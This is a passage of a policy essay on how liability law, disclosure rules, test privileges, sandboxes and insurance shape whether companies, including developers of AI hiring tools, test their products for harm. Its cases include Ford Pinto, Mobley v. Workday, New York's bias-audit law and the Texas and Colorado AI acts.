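
### Why makers of toxic products chose ignorance

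Wendy Wagner, a US law professor, thinks that Shavell overlooked where claimants get their evidence. In the United States, someone who blames a chemical for a cancer must present scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. Often only the manufacturer could do that research at a reasonable cost, since it knows what is in the product. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) says the courts offer "immunity for ignorance", because a claim usually fails at the outset if the manufacturer has done no research.

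Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tests may find a hazard and give claimants the evidence they lacked. Some US states protect a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but others don't, and claimants can often choose where to sue. A testing programme that falls slightly short of the standard may give the manufacturer no protection, while its results remain available to claimants.

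Regulators also gave manufacturers a reason not to look for hazards. A manufacturer that reported a possible hazard could expect demands for more tests or limits on sales, whereas one with nothing to report would probably hear no more. Only about 17% of the notices that companies filed for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. Public laboratories could not supply all the missing information. By 1987, the US government had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 chemicals that its agencies had nominated.

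Wagner wrote that no toxicity research was available at the time for more than 80% of chemicals on the market. That fits the theory, but companies might also have skipped the tests because they were expensive and nobody required them. Wagner acknowledged that nobody seemed to have measured how liability affects testing for harms of this kind. The figures also predate 2016, when Congress strengthened the US law on chemicals.

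The argument holds only when the harm appears late or has many possible causes, the claimant has to prove what caused it, and no one but the manufacturer is likely to do the research. Wagner does not apply it to injuries that appear immediately, because a person burned by a faulty heater can prove the cause without the manufacturer's help.

A lost interview is more like the cancer than the burn, because its cause is hard to trace. The parent might have lost out because of the tool, a better applicant or a recruiter in a hurry, and even the company can't tell which. But an outsider with access to the tool could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and find the penalty in days. A company that avoids testing to limit its liability is therefore also relying on nobody else being able to test its product.

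*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) extends its argument from companies that neglect tests to those that manipulate the scientific record, particularly in medicine. A company that sells hiring tools could do something similar without falsifying data, for example by forbidding customers to publish tests of its tools.

### What a test record does to the CV calculation

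In the basic calculation, the test is worth €44,000 to a developer that bears 20% of the €5 million loss whether or not it tests. Now suppose the test record makes the developer easier to sue. The tool passed, but the record shows that parents scored lower than other applicants by an amount the company considered tolerable. When the defect turns out to be serious, the parents' lawyers use the record to prove what went wrong.

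| Share of the loss if it didn't test | Share of the loss if it tested | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | €44,000 |
| 20% | 60% | €4,000 |
| 20% | 100% | −€36,000 |
| 40% | 60% | €104,000 |
| 100% | 100% | €224,000, because it would shelve an untested tool |

If the record raises the developer's share to 60%, the test is worth almost nothing to the developer. At 100%, the developer would lose money even on a free test. It breaks even at 64% if the test is free and at 42% if the test costs €22,000 in recruiters' time. If the developer bears the whole loss with or without the record, launching an untested tool would lose it €140,000 on average, so it would shelve the tool and earn nothing. With the test, it would gain €224,000 on average, so the test is worth €224,000 to the developer, the same as to society.

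The row with 40% and 60% is the most interesting one for a legislator, because the test is worth €104,000 to the developer even though a developer that tests pays a larger share than one that doesn't. At these shares, the developer would launch even without the test. A defective tool would then reach the market in 10% of cases, compared with 2% after the test, so each percentage point of liability costs the developer €5,000 on average without the test and €1,000 with it. A one-point increase in the share paid by developers that haven't tested therefore adds five times as much to the value of testing as a one-point cut for those that have.

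The shares in the table are what the developer actually pays, which may be much less than what a court orders. A company that owns only €1 million can't pay €5 million, so full liability costs it no more than the 20% in the first row. A test record that hurts its case in court can't raise that amount, but the threat of compensation also gives the company no reason to prevent the other €4 million of harm. Legislators sometimes respond by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry insurance.

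Insurance can also weaken the reason to test. In the example with the repair, an untested company could buy full cover for about €500,000, the average harm. If it tests first, it has a 90% chance of needing no cover and a 10% chance of paying €1.8 million for the repair and the remaining harm. Testing makes the average cost much lower, but a small company might not survive the bad outcome, so it may prefer the certain premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk". They show that it can make even free information not worth having for companies that dislike risk, under either liability rule.

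In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, insurers can see how careful a company is and charge it accordingly. A real insurer may know much less, and then careful and careless companies pay similar premiums. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also point out that insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can charge more after a claim, so insured companies still have some reason to be careful. An insurer could even require the experiment with 90 recruiters before covering the CV tool.

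### Ford's crash tests

Companies have good reason to fear their own safety research, because it can be used against them in court. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was hit from behind and burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. At the trial, the victims' lawyers used Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel system could fail in a rear impact at about 20 miles an hour. Ford had known of inexpensive ways to make the car safer and had sold it without them.

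The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are paid in addition to compensation. The trial judge reduced them to $3.5 million. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld that amount, relying heavily on what Ford had learned from its crash tests.

The Ford case is a poor argument against testing. Without the tests, Ford would probably still have had to pay compensation, because the burned car was enough to show that something was wrong. The test results mattered most for the punishment, which Ford could have avoided by acting on them. In the CV example, a tool that fails the test has a 47% chance of being defective, compared with 10% before the test. A company that sells the tool anyway is taking a much bigger risk than one that didn't test, so it makes sense for a court to treat that company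 more harshly.

A record of test results is a more serious deterrent to testing when the results are ambiguous. A company can fix a clear failure, but it can't act on all of 40 slightly worrying results. If harm later occurs, a lawyer can pick out the result that pointed to it.

### What developers have to pay for in the EU

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on compensation for faulty products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) explains that the directive covers AI systems and software, including software that customers use over the internet. The invented CV tool is therefore a product under the directive.

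Liability is strict. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Several rules make it harder for a developer to benefit from having no evidence:

- If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
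- The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that they are likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions, and good test records would help. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls the penalty for refusing disclosure a powerful incentive to cooperate. A court might also treat the AI Act's duty to test as a mandatory safety requirement. If so, a developer that skipped the required tests on an AI medical device could face a presumption that the device was defective.

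A company can also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may withhold this defence for some products. The test is objective, so a company's own ignorance does not excuse it. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997, in a case about the old directive, that the most advanced accessible knowledge counts, whatever companies in the industry usually do. A developer therefore can't use the defence if it chose not to try a published method that would have revealed the problem. This test is stricter than the draft standard on risk management, which defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice.

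The directive's rules for AI that can injure people are fairly close to the last row of the table, where the developer bears the loss whether or not it tested. The directive also covers defects introduced by software updates while the manufacturer still controls the product, which gives the developer a reason to test each new version.

But the directive does very little for the parents in the CV example. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they did not use for work. According to its introductory text, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. A parent who only lost the interview therefore has no claim, while one who became clinically depressed after the rejection might, though proving that the tool caused the illness would be very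 hard. Many of the systems in Annex III of the AI Act mostly cause the excluded kinds of harm.

Those parents have to rely on discrimination law, which usually makes the employer responsible. EU law shifts the burden of proof once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, but they must first find those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to give any information can count as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Data protection law can also provide compensation if someone processed the applicant's data unlawfully. The company that built the tool may never appear in the case, so 20% could well overestimate its share.

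A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that the provider's or deployer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission gave the example of a person who suffered discrimination in a recruitment process that used AI. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

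The proposal would not have made liability for discrimination strict, but a company with no tests to disclose could have faced a presumption it was unable to rebut. That would have raised the share that a developer pays if it hasn't tested its system. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) go further in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* and argue for making liability the main way of regulating AI. They argue that companies would then have to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach. They would divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm comes from.

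That would suit the CV tool, where the bias comes from the developer's data and the over-trusting recruiter works for the employer. But it works only if breaches come to light, and Wagner argues that the people harmed may lack the evidence to prove one. That is why disclosure rules and presumptions matter, and the EU has adopted them for exploding batteries and faulty medical software but not for biased hiring.

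### Can job applicants sue the developer in the United States?

American claimants can use a manufacturer's failure to test as evidence of negligence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by a worker who had installed asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert and has a duty to test its product. But a claimant usually still has to show that a proper test would have revealed the danger and that acting on the result would have prevented the injury. Nobody knows what a test that was never run would have found, so a manufacturer that breaches its duty to test can still benefit from Wagner's immunity for ignorance.

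Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest using the AI system itself as another source of evidence. When a system causes harm, courts would examine how it works, including any built-in safeguards, to judge how much care its makers took. A company could not avoid that examination by keeping no test files. But the proposal is a method for weighing evidence, and claimants would still need access to the system.

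Discrimination law is a more direct threat to a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications. Every employer rejected him. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

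In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. The judge reasoned that a company to which an employer hands over the job of rejecting applicants can be liable under the same laws as the employer. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

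The case matters for testing because some of the claims don't depend on intent. They allege disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group much more than others. Claimants can try to prove this with statistics from the tool's own records, so a developer can't protect itself just by never calculating them. A study showing that the scores predict good work would help the developer's defence. In terms of the table, this kind of liability raises the developer's share whether or not it has tested.

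Liability could also make the company more careful about what it writes down, because claimants can ask for its internal bias tests. If the company expects a lawsuit, it may run the tests through its lawyers to try to keep them confidential. It would still have an incentive to find the bias, but employers and applicants wouldn't learn about it. And because this kind of claim is new for software suppliers, a developer deciding whether to test has to guess how large its share of the liability will be.

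### What happened when New York made bias audits compulsory

New York City tried to remove the choice of whether to test for bias. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

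The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. But a published ratio of 0.5 would help any rejected applicant who wanted to sue.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths guideline.

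Wright and colleagues don't read this as mass disobedience. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than anything else, conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that uses no tool or one that is breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

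The employers' discretion might also explain the good scores. If an employer that receives a bad audit can reconsider whether its tool is covered, then legally required disclosure is close to voluntary in practice. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that companies will then publish good results and withhold bad ones, and that outsiders won't be able to tell why some companies publish nothing. The 18 audits fit that prediction but can't confirm it, because employers with fair tools may have been more willing to have them audited.

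The fine for a first violation is up to $500, and later ones carry fines of $500 to $1,500. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so a year of unaudited use could cost more than $500,000. But fines only deter those who expect to be fined. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

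The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Part of the reason was the city's telephone helpline, which sent most of the auditors' test calls about the law to the wrong place. But even a perfect helpline would not have produced many complaints, because applicants who never receive a notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

New York's experience suggests two practical problems with giving the CV company a duty to test. First, if the company or its customers can decide whether the duty applies, those with the worst results have the most reason to decide that it doesn't. The AI Act's filter leaves a similar decision to the provider. Second, an authority that waits for complaints about a harm nobody can see will rarely find anyone who has skipped the test.

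### How AI developers actually decide

There is very little direct evidence of how liability affects testing by AI developers. The theories describe what a company would do if it calculated carefully. Wagner's evidence comes from chemicals, and the New York study counted what employers published, so it can't show whether developers changed how much they tested in private. Court cases such as Ford's are a biased sample, because a company that finds a fault in time and repairs it rarely ends up in court.

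Developers also have commercial reasons to test. A CV tool that ranks obviously unsuitable people first will lose customers, so the company would check its accuracy even if nobody could sue. Liability is more likely to affect tests for harms that customers don't notice, such as a tool's penalty for career breaks. The organisations FRA interviewed looked mostly at technical and business risks, which is consistent with this.

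Researchers could use the new EU directive to study this question. From December 2026, developers of AI that can injure people will face strict liability and wider disclosure, while developers of hiring tools will see little change in their liability for discrimination. Researchers could compare what each group tests before and after that date. They would have to account for the AI Act's requirements, which start at different times for the two groups. They would also need to see companies' unpublished tests, and companies worried about lawsuits have good reason to refuse.

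## Which legal protections encourage developers to test?

A company that fears its own test results might test more if the law limited how others could use them against it. Some laws keep test records out of court, some spare a company penalties for faults it found itself, and a few protect outsiders who test somebody else's product.

Whether a legal protection encourages testing depends heavily on its terms. In an earlier example, the CV company pays 20% of the loss from a defective tool if it never tested the tool, but 60% if it did, because the parents' lawyers use the test record against it. Suppose the test costs €22,000.

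| Rule | Value of the test to the company | Chance that a defective tool reaches the market |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | €4,000, so it doesn't test | 10% |
| The record stays out of court, so the company pays 20% either way | €44,000 | 2% |
| The company pays nothing if it tests and withholds a tool that fails | €64,000 | 2% |
| The company pays nothing if it tests, whatever it does next | €100,000 | 10% |

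Under the last rule, the company would buy the test and ignore the result, since selling a faulty tool would cost it nothing. Protection must therefore depend on the company acting on what it finds. Even then, full immunity makes the test worth only €20,000 more than keeping the record out of court does, and it leaves the parents without compensation. A legislator could add the same €20,000 by making a company that skips the test pay 24% of the loss instead of 20%.

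### The self-test privilege in US credit law

Congress created a privilege for lenders in 1996. It covers tests of compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and a parallel privilege exists under the Fair Housing Act (Federal Reserve Board, 1997). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the current conditions, with commentary, in Regulation B, *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*.

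A bank might hire two people to pose as borrowers with the same income and debts but of different races, and compare how its staff treat them. Government agencies can't obtain the results to investigate whether the bank violated the Act, and neither agencies nor applicants can use them to prove a violation in a lawsuit. If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the bank keeps this privilege only if it takes action reasonably likely to remedy the cause and the effects. That can mean changing a policy, retraining staff or compensating a real applicant whom the test identified as a victim.

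The bank remains liable for the discrimination itself. Applicants can still sue and use its loan files as evidence. Once a court has found a violation, or the bank has admitted one, the test results can help determine the penalty or remedy. The privilege doesn't apply to a lawsuit brought only under a state's lending law. The bank also loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results or uses them in its defence, so it can't show a court the favourable results and withhold the rest.

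Several kinds of test fall outside the privilege:

- statistical analysis of existing loan files, because it creates no new data
- tests that a law or public authority requires
- tests designed for another purpose, such as measuring customer satisfaction, even if they happen to reveal discrimination

The privilege would probably cover a bank that ran invented pairs of applications through its credit-scoring model, although the regulation doesn't mention models. It would not cover calculating impact ratios from last year's applications or testing the model on held-out loan files, so it leaves out the tests that best show what a model does to real applicants. The privilege belongs to lenders, so it doesn't help the CV company, and it would cover a software supplier's own tests only if a lender authorised them.

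The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The new rule says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, discrimination that requires no intent. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports only one change to the self-test section, the removal of a phrase about prospective applicants.

The indirect effect could be larger. A self-test must be designed to check compliance with the Act, so a test for disparate impact may not qualify if the Act no longer covers it. Some state laws allow disparate-impact claims against lenders, and the Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A bank that tests its car-loan model for disparate impact could therefore create evidence for a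 state lawsuit, with no federal protection for the test results. A fair-housing group has asked a federal court to strike down the new rule.

### The Texas testing defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company is not liable under the Act if it discovers its violation through testing, including red teaming, or through feedback from others. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's risk management profile for generative AI. The Act does not protect the company's records.

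The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general also can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so testing before launch carries no risk of a fine under the Act. The penalty for each violation that can't be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000.

The testing defence doesn't mention repair, so a company that found a fault and carried on selling could argue that it owes nothing, as in the last row of the table. A court might well reject that reading. But companies face little liability anyway, because the Act says that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. The CV company never meant to penalise parents, and a company that did would probably know without testing.

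The defence applies only when the attorney general sues under the Act, so rejected applicants can still bring claims under federal discrimination law. After a complaint, the attorney general can also demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any known limitations of the system.

### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado wrote a better defence but repealed it before it took effect. To use it under the 2024 act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a company would have had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through red teaming, user feedback or internal review, and that it complied with a recognised risk management framework. The defence would have applied only to actions by the attorney general, not to applicants' claims under other laws.

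Colorado postponed its AI Act from February to June 2026. In April, xAI challenged the law in court, and a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which has no testing defence and drops the duties to manage risks and carry out impact assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

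The new law gives developers a mild reason not to look for problems. They must tell deployers about a system's "known limitations" and known risks, so a developer that hasn't tested has less to disclose. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation, but the attorney general doesn't have to give that time to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that found a bias and left it out of its documents could therefore lose those 60 days, a risk it would have avoided by not testing.

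Other parts of the law have the opposite effect. If an employer rejects an applicant with the help of such a tool, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The parents in the CV example would then learn that software had ranked them. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault, and a court might count skipping an obvious test as fault. Complying with the new law is no defence to those claims.

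The law is due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Enforcement may start later, because the court order suspending it also covers replacement laws and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

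### Relief from fines in sandboxes

The EU's AI Act offers its clearest protection inside regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the testing. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and conditions and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Otherwise, fines for breaching a provider's main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The protection covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance.

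Participants remain liable for damage to third parties. If a parent lost an interview because of unlawful discrimination in a trial of the CV tool at the council, that parent would have the same claim as anyone else. The public authority would also see the problem, which would make it harder to conceal.

A company that tests outside a sandbox gets no such promise. When authorities set a fine under Article 99, they must consider whether the company reported the breach itself and what it did to limit the harm, but the company can't know in advance how much this will reduce the fine.

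Texas also has a sandbox, which goes further in some respects. Participants can test a system on the market for up to 36 months, and the state can't punish them for breaking laws it has waived for the test. The state can't waive the AI law's own bans. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback.

### Evidence from environmental audits

Environmental law has the longest experience with this kind of protection. Starting in 1993, many US states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, waived penalties for violations that companies reported and fixed, or did both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed keeping audits secret and adopted its own policy in 1995. Under that policy, the EPA waives or reduces the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, reports it promptly and corrects it. The EPA can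 still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law.

Immunity seems to increase disclosure. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had immunity for what they reported. Facilities were also more likely to report if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, which suggests that leniency matters more to companies that expect to be caught.

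There is weaker evidence that the state laws increased inspection itself. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that they led companies to audit more. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies reported under the EPA's policy with those the agency found itself, and concluded that the self-reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork. However, Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance, though companies that volunteer may be the ones that would have improved anyway.

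The comparison with AI is strongest on incentives, since a chemical plant and a software company both have reason to fear that their own records will be used against them. It is weaker on enforcement, because an inspector can measure what comes out of a pipe and compare it with a legal limit, but no authority routinely inspects hiring tools, and the law sets no limit on wrongful rejections. If immunity works mainly where companies expect inspections, it would probably do little to encourage testing of hiring tools until authorities start checking them.

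### What insurers can do

An insurer can require tests without waiting for legislation. If the CV company had to pay the whole €5 million loss from a defective tool, insurance would cost at least €500,000 for an untested tool but about €120,000 for one that had passed the test, because a tool that passes has a 2.4% chance of being defective rather than 10%. The saving of about €380,000 would be many times the cost of the recruiters' time.

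Insurance can also discourage testing. A company applying for cover generally has to disclose problems it knows about. A company with a bad test result may therefore pay more or be refused cover, while one that never tested can truthfully say it knows of no problems. An insurer can remove that advantage by refusing to cover untested tools.

Some insurers avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the industry. Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, for example, Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's market that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before insuring it.

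The new exclusions may matter little for the CV tool, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage and wouldn't normally pay for a lost interview. The employer would claim on its employment practices policy and the developer on its professional liability policy. If those policies also excluded AI, a developer with enough money to pay claims itself would have a stronger reason to test, but applicants harmed by a developer without that money might never be paid.

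Colorado's new law gives insurers a larger role. It voids most contract terms that would make an employer or a developer pay for the other's discrimination, but lets both claim on insurance. A developer that can no longer pass the cost to its customers has to bear it or persuade an insurer to cover it.

### Can protection hide harm from victims?

The main objection to these protections is that a company may learn that it has harmed people and legally not tell them. Under the US credit rule, for example, a lender that discovers discrimination by using people who pose as borrowers must fix the cause, but doesn't have to search its old files for real applicants who were harmed.

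Suppose the same rule covered the CV tool. After six months, the company runs pairs of CVs through it, finds the penalty for career breaks and removes it. That spares about 350 parents in the next six months. The company doesn't tell the 350 who have already lost an interview, and they can't use its results in court. If the company would never have tested without the privilege, they are no worse off, because the evidence wouldn't exist. If it would have tested anyway to satisfy its customers, they have lost their best evidence even though the privilege didn't prompt the test. It is hard to know which kind of company is more common, so a broad privilege risks weakening people's claims without leading to more testing.

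Requiring prompt repair helps only future applicants. Disclosure to a regulator does more for past applicants, because the regulator could order the company to trace them. The EPA makes disclosure a condition of leniency, but under the credit rule, a lender that voluntarily gives its results to an agency loses the privilege.

For hiring tools, it seems better to spare companies fines if they disclose and fix the problems they find, while still letting applicants claim compensation. The AI Act's sandbox rule comes close to this. Such protection won't persuade a company to test if it fears lawsuits more than fines, but a legal privilege for test results would reassure that company by making it harder for applicants to win compensation.

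### Protecting outside testers

Outsiders can find harms that a company would rather not look for, and they have no reason to keep the results secret. But they may also face legal threats. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, US researchers wanted to create false profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination, but feared prosecution under a computer crime law because the sites' terms forbade it. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking such terms is not a crime under that law. A website can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract.

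*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith, provided the researchers follow rules on reporting what they find. Researchers would remain responsible for harm they caused outside those rules, for instance by publishing personal data. A company with something to hide can decline to make the promise or interpret "good faith" narrowly, so legislators may have to require these protections.

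Even a legal right to test wouldn't be enough for the CV tool, because only employers can see its scores. A researcher could send pairs of invented applications to employers and count the replies, but would need a great many pairs to separate the tool's effect from the recruiters' choices. An employer could let the researcher test the tool directly if its contract allowed it. A law that voided contract terms against independent testing would therefore help more than a promise not to sue. It would also give the developer a reason to find the penalty for career breaks before somebody else does.
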